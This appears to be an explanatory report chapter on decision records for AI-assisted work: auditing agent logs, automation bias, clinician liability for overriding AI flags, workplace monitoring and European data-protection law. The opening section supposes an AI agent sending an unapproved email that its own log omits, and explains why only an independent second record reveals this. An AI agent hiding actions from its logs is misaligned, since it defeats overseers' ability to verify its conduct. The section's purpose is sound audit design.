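All of these calculations assume that the record is complete. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that a log written only by the party under audit cannot establish this. Their example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. (For simplicity, the version here treats all emails alike.)

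The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sent three emails, a person approved each of them, and the agent's log lists all three. In the second, the agent also sent a fourth, unapproved email that the log omits. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both. The claim "a person approved every email" is true in the first history and false in the second, so an auditor who wants to avoid false verdicts has to call it undecidable.

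Digital signatures and hash chains protect the entries in a log, but they cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. In a hash chain, each entry contains a code computed from the one before, which makes later changes detectable. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

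The auditor therefore needs a second record from a source that the audited party does not control. For the emails, this could be a mail server that handles every outgoing message and is run by another team. If the server shows four emails and the agent's log shows three, the log is incomplete. A benefits office that says a caseworker reviewed every claim before payments stopped could compare its decision records with the payment system. If 1,040 payments stopped and only 1,000 decision records exist, the office needs to explain the other 40. Matching totals would not prove that the reviews were careful. Zhao and colleagues stress that an approval does not show what the approver understood, and Brandes likewise holds that nobody can establish a record's truth from the record alone.

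A claim that someone approved every email is easier to disprove than to support. One email without a recorded approval disproves it, as long as the list of approvals is complete. If the firm lost the approvals for that hour when it moved its data, the missing approval proves nothing. The same condition protects staff, because a manager has to show that the log would have recorded a caseworker opening a document before concluding that the caseworker never opened it.

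### Access logs in malpractice cases

The access logs that lawyers use in malpractice cases have similar limits. American courts have ordered hospitals to hand over these logs, and lawyers compare them with what the staff remember. If a log also records edits, it can show that someone changed a note after the patient came to harm.

Suppose a doctor testifies that they looked at an AI-flagged scan before sending the patient home at 14:30. If the log shows that the doctor's account first opened the scan at 16:05, there is serious reason to doubt the testimony. The doctor might have seen the scan earlier on a colleague's screen, but would then have to explain when and with whom.

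If the log instead shows that the account opened the scan at 14:10, this helps the doctor much less than the later time would have hurt them. As with a caseworker's clicks, opening the scan does not prove that the doctor noticed the flag or gave it any weight. The entry could even name the wrong person if someone left the computer unattended or shared a login.

Missing entries need similar care, because a radiologist may have telephoned the doctor with the result. The hospital also usually controls the log, so Zhao and colleagues' result applies here too. The phone system's call records, or the AI supplier's own record of when it delivered the flag, could serve as the second source.

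## How being recorded changes decisions

Recording a decision can change it, because the caseworker knows that someone may read the record later. People who expect to answer for a decision may check the AI's advice more carefully, but they may also choose whatever will be easiest to defend, which is often what the AI recommended. Experiments give some support to both effects.

### Pilots and students with automated aids

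*Accountability and Automation Bias* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reports the best-known experiment, which used a flight simulation. According to the summary in *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, automation bias can fall when people have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountable participants missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to flag and followed wrong advice less often.

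In both cases, people were accountable for the quality of their work. A benefits office that uses its records mainly to count minutes per claim would be holding staff accountable for speed, so it shouldn't expect the same improvement.

A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students the experimenters had made accountable.

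Professionals may respond less than students to being held accountable. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots using airline-style automation. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked more and made fewer errors, but that comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also answer for their flying every day, so one more demand from an experimenter may have changed little. Doctors and caseworkers are probably more like the pilots than the students.

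Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation, the student experiments above. In both, a researcher was present and acted as an authority figure. A caseworker usually works alone but knows that the system keeps records.

Wilkins therefore ran an experiment without an authority figure. Forty people played a simulation alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: how many resources the players shared, their own score and their partner's score. This suggests that accountability can affect behaviour without a supervisor nearby. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of being recorded from that of expecting an interview,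 because Wilkins changed both at once. It was also short, and Wilkins notes that nobody knew how long such effects last. A caseworker whose every claim goes on record may stop thinking about the recording within weeks.

More recent work on AI advice gives reasons for caution. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. An incentive differs from having to explain oneself, but both are common ways of making people careful. The finding matters for records because an unsure caseworker ought to defer the claim or ask a supervisor.

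### Answering for the process or the outcome

In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguished process accountability from outcome accountability. Under process accountability, the caseworker has to explain how they reached the decision, for example whether they read the wage statement and the employer's letter. Under outcome accountability, they have to answer for the result, such as whether the claimant had been overpaid.

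Laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability, which means judging people on their method rather than their results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which it led people to search for more information, estimate probabilities better and put less additional effort into failing projects. One proposed explanation is that being judged on a result they can't fully control causes people stress, which may make them think more rigidly. People judged on their method know they are safe if the method is sound.

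A benefits office also has a practical reason to prefer it. The office seldom learns whether the claims it closed involved an overpayment, so it cannot hold anyone accountable for those outcomes.

Even so, the laboratory results may not hold outside the laboratory. Patil and colleagues point out that most participants did not know what their evaluators considered a good procedure, so they had to prepare for any objection, which made them think harder. Tetlock, in an interview with Government Executive (2017), said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said the helpful forms make people answer to an audience whom they respect and whose views they do not know, without pressing them to justify what they have already said or done.

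The caseworker in the example knows the audience's views, because office guidance suggests an investigation for scores above 75. Following the score is the easiest choice to defend, whatever is in the file. Patil and colleagues warn that heavy-handed process accountability can lead people to conform to accepted practice even when it is defective.

The effect also depends on the type of task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgements from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability on relatively simple tasks, but not on complex ones, where people had to weigh a whole pattern of cues. Checking whether two wage figures match is a simple task, while deciding what a £270 gap means when there is also a letter about travel costs is closer to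 a complex one.

Having to give reasons may also improve accuracy less than an office would hope. *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports the finding stated in its title. The claimant still needs the reason, but the office shouldn't assume that writing it down improved the decision.

Small differences in how an office asks for an account could change its effect. A box labelled "Justify this override", for example, conveys distrust before anyone reads the answer. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to "help us to understand" with demanding that they justify or defend a decision. They suspect that many experiments made process accountability look good partly because participants in that condition got a respectful interview, while those who answered for outcomes often got only a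 bonus or a grade.

A chapter in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends careful field trials before organisations introduce new forms of it. A benefits office could run such a trial by recording decisions in only some teams at first and planting test claims with known answers in every team's caseload.

### When the advice stays on file

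*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on something very close to a decision record. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In the first session they had no AI advice. In the others they saw results that they believed came from AI programs, though the experimenters had written them and made 12 of the 90 wrong. In one session the radiologists were told that the AI results would be deleted, and in another, with identical results, that they would be kept.

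| Error on cases where the AI was wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary follow-up (8 healthy patients) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancer (4 patients) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Wrong AI advice accounted for most of the increase in errors, whether or not the radiologists thought it would be kept on file. Keeping it on file seems to have increased errors slightly further. This difference was statistically significant for unnecessary follow-ups (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues think the radiologists were less willing to disagree with the AI when the disagreement would be recorded.

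This is weak evidence. The analysis covers only five radiologists, because the sixth saw through the cover story and had not noticed whether the results would be kept. Five people reading eight X-rays each make 40 decisions, so the 5.5-point difference amounts to about two decisions and might disappear in a bigger sample. The radiologists also knew that no patient could sue, so the effect might be larger with real liability.

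In a further session the AI results were again kept, but the software also drew a box around any area it called suspicious. The share of cancers missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though these X-rays had no box because the AI had wrongly called them normal. The researchers suggest that the boxes on other X-rays saved effort that could be spent on these. That session always came last, so practice may have helped. Still, the result suggests that a hospital could keep the record and recover some accuracy through a better display.

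*Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the stored images. It also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

### What jurors make of a rejected warning

Radiologists have some reason for that fear. In a randomised experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Bernstein and other researchers gave more than 1,300 mock jurors a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had also missed the abnormality than if the AI had found it. Bernstein told Brown University that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

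Comparing this experiment with the team's follow-up, which Penn State described, gives an idea of the size of the penalty. Half of the jurors sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, but nearly 75% did when the radiologist had rejected the AI's correct flag after a single reading. The gap of about 25 points is only a rough guide because the jurors came from different experiments.

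In the case of the bleed that both the radiologist and the AI had missed, only a third of jurors sided with the patient once they knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. When a radiologist has rejected the AI's flag, the equivalent figure would be the share of flags that are false alarms. A juror who thinks the AI is nearly always right will see rejecting a flag as reckless, even though it is an ordinary part of the job if most flags are false alarms.

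The penalty also depends on what the AI recommended, and doctors have most to fear from a record of rejecting conventional advice. In the chemotherapy experiment by Tacconelli and colleagues, when the AI had recommended the standard dose, American lay participants rated the doctor 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. German physicians, who could serve as court experts, gave 6.03 and 5.31. Part of this difference reflects the dose itself, since a doctor who rejected the standard recommendation gave a nonstandard dose. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it earned statistically equivalent ratings.

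In comments to Penn State, Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, described the resulting incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird added that patients bear the consequences, which include extra scans and the anxiety that comes with them.

### How a record can reverse a choice

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an AI system flags a disease, and the clinician, having examined the patient, thinks the disease is only 5% likely. Each mistake is scored by how bad it would feel to the clinician. Wrongly accepting the flag scores 3, for an unnecessary test. Wrongly overriding it scores 40 if there is no record of the flag and 100 if there is, because the record makes blame more likely.

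| Choice | Cost if the disease is present (5%) | Cost if it is absent (95%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the flag | 0 | 3 | 2.85 |
| Override, no record | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Override, with a record | 100 | 0 | 5 |

Without a record, the clinician overrides the flag, because the loss from overriding is 2 and the loss from accepting is 2.85. Recording the decision raises the loss from overriding to 5, so the clinician accepts the flag even though nothing about the patient has changed.

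The same reasoning gives a general cut-off. The clinician overrides when the probability of disease is below

cut-off = cost of wrongly accepting / (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly overriding)

This threshold is 3/43, or about 7.0%, without a record and 3/103, or about 2.9%, with one. The record changes the decision only for patients whose probability of illness, as the clinician judges it, falls between these two figures.

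Whether that change is bad depends on what the extra 60 represents. Suppose the real harm of a missed disease is 40 and the rest is only blame. Among 100 patients like this one, five are ill. Accepting every flag leads to 95 unnecessary tests, with a total harm of 285, while overriding every flag leads to five missed cases, with a total harm of 200. The record has made the group worse off by 85. If instead the real harm is 100 and the clinician used to underestimate it, overriding every flag does a total harm of 500, compared with 285 for accepting them, and the record has pushed the clinician towards the better choice. A hospital that sees overrides fall after it introduces records cannot tell from the fall alone which has happened.

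### Recording acceptances as fully as overrides

If a hospital stores a name and a reason only when a clinician overrides the AI, a later reviewer has far more material for criticising clinicians who disagreed with it than for criticising those who followed it. Recording accepted advice in as much detail as rejected advice would at least stop the record itself from being one-sided.

But keeping equal records of acceptances and overrides does not make their consequences equal. If a recorded wrong override counts as a loss of 100 to the clinician, a wrong acceptance would have to count as a loss of 7.5, instead of 3, to bring the cut-off back to 7.0%. A fuller record can have that effect only if someone uses it. A patient who had an unnecessary scan is much less likely to sue than one whose disease went untreated, and an auditor who looks only at missed diagnoses will not review the unnecessary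 scan. The hospital would have to review a sample of accepted flags as well, and treat careless acceptance as seriously as careless rejection.

Equal records might work better in a benefits office. If a caseworker wrongly accepts a score of 82, the claimant has a grievance and can use the record. If the caseworker wrongly closes the claim despite the score, the overpayment may never come to light. The pressure to accept the score comes mainly from the manager, who can see at once that someone closed a claim scored 82.

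Asking for a reason whether a caseworker accepts or overrides the AI's advice also addresses an imbalance in effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. A form that requires a reason only for overrides adds this kind of work, so even a caseworker with no fear of blame has a motive to click "accept".

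Requiring a reason for either following or overriding the score narrows the difference in effort, but may not eliminate it, because typing "score above 75" takes two seconds and arguing against the score takes longer. In either case, the office could ask for one piece of evidence other than the score. That would be too slow for every routine claim, but reasonable before opening an investigation or stopping a payment.

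In the worked example, proof that the clinician had assessed the patient before seeing the flag would reduce the blame for an override, but the clinician would still accept the flag. A first reading without the AI cut the share of mock jurors siding with the patient by nearly 30%. If blame in the example fell by the same proportion, the extra cost of 60 would shrink to about 42, and a recorded override would have an expected cost of about 4.1. Overriding has the lower expected cost only if the extra cost falls below 17.

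Adding the AI's false-alarm rate to the record might reduce the blame further, since jurors were more lenient when they knew the error rates. The hospital should record the rate on the day of the decision, because a later version of the software may be more accurate and make an old override look worse than it was. Any remaining fear depends on who can use the record against the clinician and for what purpose.

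## How accountability records become staff monitoring

An office can turn decision records into personnel files step by step, without ever setting out to monitor its staff.

### From decision record to personnel file

Suppose the office starts keeping full decision records to answer claimants' complaints. Each record carries a staff number, since a reviewer may need to question the person who decided. It also has exact times, which show whether that person opened a letter early enough for it to influence the decision. The office records every claim because nobody knows in advance which claimants will complain.

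A few months later a backlog builds up, and the line manager gets access to the records to find out why. Somebody adds a page showing each caseworker's average time between seeing the AI's score and making a choice. One caseworker averages nine minutes, while the team averages four. The personnel department puts these figures next to sickness absence and last year's appraisals, and the slow caseworker receives a warning.

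In this invented case, the slow caseworker was telephoning claimants before opening investigations. The phone system is separate, so the calls appear in the decision records only as long gaps. (Ranking staff by accuracy might be no fairer, since a reviewer can rarely check enough of one person's decisions.)

| Step | Use to a reviewer | Use to a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Named user | Identifies the person to question | Attaches every figure to an employee |
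| Exact times | Establish what came before the choice | Measure speed and gaps |
| Every decision recorded | Any claimant can ask for an explanation | Covers most of the working day |
| Access for line managers | A supervisor can correct a mistake quickly | Someone who influences pay can browse the records |
| Combination with personnel data | Little | Builds a profile of the employee |
| Ranking or discipline | Little | Affects pay, duties or dismissal |

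Names, exact times and complete coverage help a claimant challenge a decision. The office could leave out the rankings and personnel data without making any claim harder to review. A supervisor could also open individual records when a problem arises, instead of using a page that compares the whole team.

### Agre's theory of capture

The slow caseworker's problem began when the office decided which parts of the job its software would record. Philip Agre's *Surveillance and capture*, from the 1990s, helps to explain this by contrasting two ways of thinking about privacy. The surveillance model uses images of watching, such as Big Brother, and comes from experience of secret police. The capture model comes from ordinary computing practice, in which organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it as it happens.

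Agre divided capture into five phases, which Chappidi and colleagues apply to record-keeping. In a benefits office, they might go as follows:

1. Analysis: the office studies how caseworkers decide claims and identifies basic units, such as opening a document or choosing an outcome.
2. Articulation: it works out how these units can fit together, which Agre called a "grammar of action". The score comes first, then the documents, then a choice with a reason.
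3. Imposition: it gets staff to work in that order, through instructions or through software that blocks an investigation until someone enters a reason.
4. Instrumentation: it installs the means to record each unit, and staff begin to adapt their behaviour to the recording.
5. Elaboration: it stores and analyses the records, merges them with others, and uses the results to change the work again.

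A grammar of action can omit part of a job or describe the official procedure instead of what people actually do. The office's grammar had no unit for phone calls, so careful work that involved calling people looked like delay.

Agre was mainly concerned with what organisations gain from tracking work. Chappidi and colleagues extend Agre's theory to records that organisations keep in order to answer to someone else. They use the term "accountability capture" for the way people and procedures change so that the organisation can produce an account. These changes may go beyond what anyone intended.

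The records may also describe a system that already tracks people. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of software that checks whether employees come to the office often enough. Documentation of how the software works could help employees discover what triggers a warning. Some employees respond to attendance rules by "coffee badging", or tapping in with their card and leaving soon afterwards. Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours, which meant it also had to collect data on when people left.

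### What 100 practitioners reported

To find out whether this happens in practice, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. They recruited 400 professionals with software development experience through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, then invited those who reported relevant experience until 100 had responded. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

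| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| Records serve to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| Records serve to check correct operation or find faults | 65% |
| Records serve to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Records serve legal or regulatory compliance | 31% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
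| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade the records | 23% |
| Possible re-use of the data is a concern | 18% |

More respondents said that records were used to monitor or improve staff performance than said they were used for legal compliance. Respondents could choose several purposes, so the same records may have served both. "Monitor or improve" covers everything from coaching to dismissal, but some comments were more specific. One respondent mentioned tracking "in case employees go rogue".

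Some of the resistance could undermine the records. One respondent described people making mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then changing the data back after the audit. An auditor who checked the data only during the audit would have seen the false version. This single account doesn't show how common the practice is, but it illustrates the risk of judging staff by the same data that auditors use.

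Of the 58 respondents who reported changes in their organisation, 50 called the changes positive. They mentioned better compliance, employee wellbeing, efficiency and fairness, and some said staff took more care over documentation. Accountability records are partly meant to have this effect, so not every change in behaviour is harmful. But the respondents included people who ran or built the systems, and the employees whose work is recorded may not welcome the same changes. Other respondents described staff who became depressed or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

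The percentages are rough. Even in a random sample of 100 people, a result of 47% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 57%, and this sample was not random. Respondents were also describing their colleagues' behaviour. They may have missed some resistance, because people who falsify records usually hide it, or mistaken other problems for resistance. One respondent said some employees evaded record-keeping because they had trouble with the technology.

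The low level of concern about re-use is also hard to interpret, because re-use might be rare in these organisations or respondents might not have thought about it. Chappidi and colleagues suspect that organisations lack the information or support to think critically about their records. That seems plausible, because many respondents who already used records to judge staff may have seen doing so as one of the records' original purposes. Whether such use is lawful depends largely on data-protection rules and, in some countries, on agreements with worker representatives.

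### Hospital and security logs

American hospitals keep access logs because HIPAA, the federal law on health information, requires them, according to *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* reports that the logs were historically used to investigate security breaches.

Researchers and hospitals now also use the event logs of electronic health records to measure how clinicians work. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* found 102 such studies from a two-and-a-half-year period, 40 of which used measures supplied by software vendors. The vendor Epic, for example, calculates "Pajama Time", which covers work on weekends and outside 7:00 am to 5:30 pm on weekdays, according to EHRIntelligence's *Standard Metrics Needed to Measure After-Hours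 Clinician EHR Work*.

These measures can help clinicians. A hospital that wants to reduce evening paperwork has to know how much there is, and the anaesthesia study used the logs to estimate workload. But a manager could use the same figures, without collecting any new data, to decide that one doctor takes too long over each patient.

In 2022, a UnitedHealth employee told the New York Times that the company monitored the digital activity of its social workers and therapists and that the resulting scores affected their pay. Becker's Hospital Review's *UnitedHealth tracks AI use among some staff* recounts the report and adds that another employee confirmed similar practices in the insurance division.

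Security software can combine far more information about each employee. *Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024) examines products from Microsoft and the security company Forcepoint that help employers detect cyberattacks, data leaks and misconduct. These products can draw on activity logs from office software, emails, door badges and personnel systems. They score and rank employees by risk, and let investigators search employees' past activity. Microsoft's Sentinel can access up to seven years of data.

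Microsoft and Forcepoint both suggest using performance reviews to help spot risky employees. Someone with a poor review may then be watched more closely, which gives the employer more chances to find something else wrong. Forcepoint also offered to detect "decreased productivity" directly. Microsoft acknowledges that its systems can raise false alarms, but Christl warns that managers may still treat an employee differently after repeated alerts.

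Christl worked mainly from software documentation, training videos and marketing, so the study establishes what employers can do with these products, but not how many do it. But some vendors promote wider uses. Splunk's *When Your Fraud Detection Tool Doubles as a Wellness Check* proposes that personnel departments use fraud detection analytics to start conversations with employees whose habits have changed. The conversation may be friendly, but the employee may not have expected a fraud detection system to prompt it.

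### Scored calls and tracked AI use

Call centres have recorded their staff since at least the 1990s, but supervisors used to assess only a sample of calls, whereas AI can assess them all. In October 2026 the Guardian reported that Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises on wills, probate and estates, was using AI to assess every call handled by several dozen staff. Many of their callers have recently lost a relative.

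Co-op Legal Services uses an OpenAI model to assess more than 50 aspects of each customer call, according to *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), bdnews24's summary of the Guardian's report. Another summary, N1's *Promatraju vas. Bilježe apsolutno svaku riječ*, says managers see percentage scores and whether a call met each criterion, and use the data to analyse employees' performance. The firm also uses the system to find ways for staff to sell more. One worker said the AI monitors every word, unlike a person who occasionally listens in to check compliance.

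The Co-op rejected the criticism. It described the AI as part of its quality assurance and said that the tool supports staff and does not make decisions. But a manager who reads a low score and decides how to treat an employee is making a decision with AI advice, like the caseworker who saw the 82. To contest that decision, the employee would need a record of what the manager saw and whether the manager listened to the call.

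The Co-op's approach is part of a wider change. Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* describes a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers at British call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents were under constant voice recording, typically with software that analyses the sentiment of calls. Union representatives said sentiment-related scores could change the variable part of agents' pay by up to 40%.

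Some workers reported that their scores had dropped without explanation after the software was introduced. Managers and developers usually told them that the software analysed only the technical content of a call, but many workers suspected that accent or tone also mattered. They may be wrong, but workers who cannot see the scoring criteria cannot check. In some call centres they can ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while in others this is difficult.

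Employers have also begun to track how much their staff use AI. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that UnitedHealth was checking whether some staff at its subsidiary Optum used tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot at least once a day. Becker's Hospital Review obtained a training document describing a dashboard that flags "adoption gaps". UnitedHealth says its AI programme is meant to train staff and transform how they work.

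Decision records would show whether staff follow the AI's answers, which query counts do not. An employer that wanted more AI use could therefore treat frequent overrides as a sign of reluctance. A caseworker would then have a reason besides fear of blame to accept a score they doubted.

Employers can also find new uses for staff data besides judging staff. Meta planned to collect data from its employees to train AI agents. After staff objected, Meta let them pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time, according to the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. N1 reports that Meta temporarily stopped tracking keystrokes in the summer of 2026.

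### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to examine some of these records, such as improving training. *Tackling the Burden of Electronic Health Record Use Among Physicians* describes a mental health organisation that used data on how staff worked with its record system to find out where each user was having difficulty and tailor their training. It also used measures such as documentation time per patient to check whether speech recognition had helped. Without such data, the organisation might have spent money on software that didn't save staff time.

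Monitoring can also protect employees. For example, a location device can help rescuers find a worker after an accident. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about British public services, records calls between its intake caseworkers and complainants. Its *Casework call recording policy* gives the protection of staff as one reason for refusing to stop a recording when a complainant asks. If a complainant later accused a caseworker of being rude, the recording could clear the caseworker.

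Fraud and security breaches are harder to investigate without named records. If someone has been selling claimants' details, the agency needs to know who opened the files. Christl accepts that organisations must protect themselves from cyberattacks, data loss and crime, and that the law requires some of this protection. Closer monitoring may also be justified for a few people, such as a server administrator whose account an attacker could use to cause serious damage.

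Protecting the public is another strong reason to allow decision records to be used to examine employees' conduct. Cigna's records of how quickly doctors denied claims were data about staff performance, and they revealed a practice that patients could hardly have discovered themselves. A complete ban on such use would have made the practice easier to hide. Whoever designed the process may still be responsible, so the employer should examine its own instructions before it disciplines the doctors.

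These purposes rarely require a permanent ranking of everyone. An investigator can examine one suspect's records for the relevant dates, and a trainer can often start with figures for the whole team. If a caseworker needs individual coaching, the office can share the figures with the caseworker and the trainer without sending them to the personnel department. Constantly comparing employees needs a different justification, usually that it makes people work better.

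### Performance and stress

Research gives little support to that justification. In a meta-analysis, Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) statistically combined earlier studies covering 94 independent samples and 23,461 people. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, but it was associated with more stress.

In a second meta-analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 independent samples and found similar results. They had expected monitoring to improve performance, because an employer who can see employees slacking off can respond. An earlier meta-analysis had also found a benefit.

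| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting resources or deliberately working less | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The correlation with performance is practically zero, and the others are small. The correlation of 0.11 with stress means that monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress. Stress in monitored jobs may also have other causes. Many field studies took place in call centres, where the work is highly standardised with or without monitoring. However, Siegel and colleagues think that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects in real workplaces. In one such study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, whereas monitoring at work can last for years.

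Monitoring can also work in some cases even when its average effect is near zero. Siegel and colleagues cite a study of airline captains who saved more fuel under monitoring, especially when they had a target. Fuel consumption is easy to measure and reducing it was the aim, whereas minutes per claim are a poor measure of a caseworker's work. The meta-analyses are consistent with the experiments in which accountability for accuracy reduced errors, because holding someone to account for a sound decision differs from measuring their output all day.

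The effects of monitoring may also depend on whether an algorithm or a person does it. In one experiment in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, 117 people worked on a task while monitored by one or the other. Those monitored by the algorithm felt less autonomous and produced an average of 6.18 ideas, compared with 7.74 in the other group. In the algorithm group, 11.7% criticised the surveillance, compared with nobody in the other group. The experiment was short and had no unmonitored group, so it cannot show whether people would get used to the algorithm or how either group would have performed without monitoring.

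*The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* covers a sample of the general working population in Europe, whereas earlier research had often looked at particular occupations such as logistics. It found a weak but consistent association between algorithmic management and self-reported health problems, even after allowing for familiar sources of stress at work. Monitoring appeared to matter more than the systems' other functions. This association cannot prove that monitoring caused the problems.

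Some people can be seriously harmed even when average effects are weak. *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers* (Information Age, 2026) cites a union's account of a warehouse where a productivity tool measured staff so closely that some reportedly had panic attacks before going in. Unions have an interest in publicising the worst cases, but an average would not reveal them.

The effects of monitoring depend partly on how employers do it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the 94-sample analysis, found that employees had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a 2026 review, concludes that feedback does less damage to people's sense of autonomy when it helps them improve and is separate from automatic discipline.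 In the British call centres, workers felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct the AI's mistakes and staff could challenge their scores. If someone had discussed the nine-minute average with the caseworker before any warning, they would have learned about the phone calls.

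## Data-protection limits on records about staff

European data-protection law would let the benefits office keep most of the caseworker's decision record, but would make it much harder to use those records to rank staff. The main law is the GDPR, which applies in EU countries and, in a slightly different version, in Britain. Human rights law also protects private life, and in two cases courts applying it have found fault both with keeping too little information about staff and with collecting it without warning.

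### Two judgments from Strasbourg

In the early 1990s a Finnish nurse worked in the eye clinic of a public hospital where she was also a patient, because she was HIV-positive. In early 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew. All hospital staff had free access to the patient register at the time, according to the European Court of Human Rights, which later heard her case as *I v. Finland*. The register showed only the last five times a file had been consulted, and it identified the hospital unit but not the person. The nurse sued in Finland and lost because she could not prove that anyone had read her file improperly.

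In 2008 the Strasbourg court held that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life, and it considered the burden of proof unfair. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Right to Privacy Requires Strict Controls, Safeguards and Protection of Health Information* recounts that she would have been in a better position if the hospital had limited access to the staff treating her or kept a log of everyone who opened the file. A log alone might not have been enough, since SCL's *Data Security and Human Rights* notes that the court wanted protection that prevents unauthorised access. A proper log could also have cleared the colleagues who had never opened the file.

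The second case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, concerned a sales engineer whose employer had asked him to set up a messaging account for customers. The company monitored the account, found private messages to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use. In 2017 the court found a violation by eleven votes to six, according to SCL's *Employee Monitoring* (2017). The Council of Europe's *Monitoring an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* explains that the Romanian courts had not established whether he knew in advance that the company might monitor his messages.

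Woods (2017), a professor of internet law, lists six issues that national courts should examine in such cases. The table applies them to the invented office where the manager compared average decision times and the slowest caseworker received a warning.

| Issue | The benefits office |
|---|---|
| Clear notice in advance | Staff knew only that the records were for answering complaints |
| Extent and intrusion | Every claim, all day, but times and not private messages |
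| Justification | A backlog, which is a good reason to examine the process |
| Less intrusive methods | Averages for the whole team might have located the delay |
| Consequences for the employee | A formal warning |
| Safeguards | Nobody asked the caseworker about the gaps before the warning |

The office has a reasonable justification and did not read anyone's private messages, so its conduct is less intrusive than the Romanian company's. It does badly on the other points. The Strasbourg court also expects employees to have a remedy in national courts.

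The two judgments are compatible. An office can log the name of everyone who opens a claimant's file, tell staff about the log, and let only people who investigate improper access read the log. That would give a claimant the evidence the Finnish nurse lacked without letting every manager look through records of an employee's working day.

### Why consent is a weak basis

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one such basis, but it must be freely given, and a caseworker asked to sign a consent form may reasonably fear the consequences of refusing. For this reason, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers consent problematic for most data processing at work, as stated in its 2020 guidelines on consent.

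Consent would also protect claimants poorly, because a caseworker can withdraw it at any time, and the office would then have to delete the data unless another legal basis applied. A caseworker who had made a serious mistake could withdraw consent when the claimant complained.

Employees can sometimes give valid consent. Under a law in the German state of Hesse, employers had to consider the employee's dependency, but consent could still be free if the employee benefited or both sides wanted the same thing. A caseworker who volunteers for a short eye-tracking study to improve the claim page might give valid consent, as long as refusing has no consequences.

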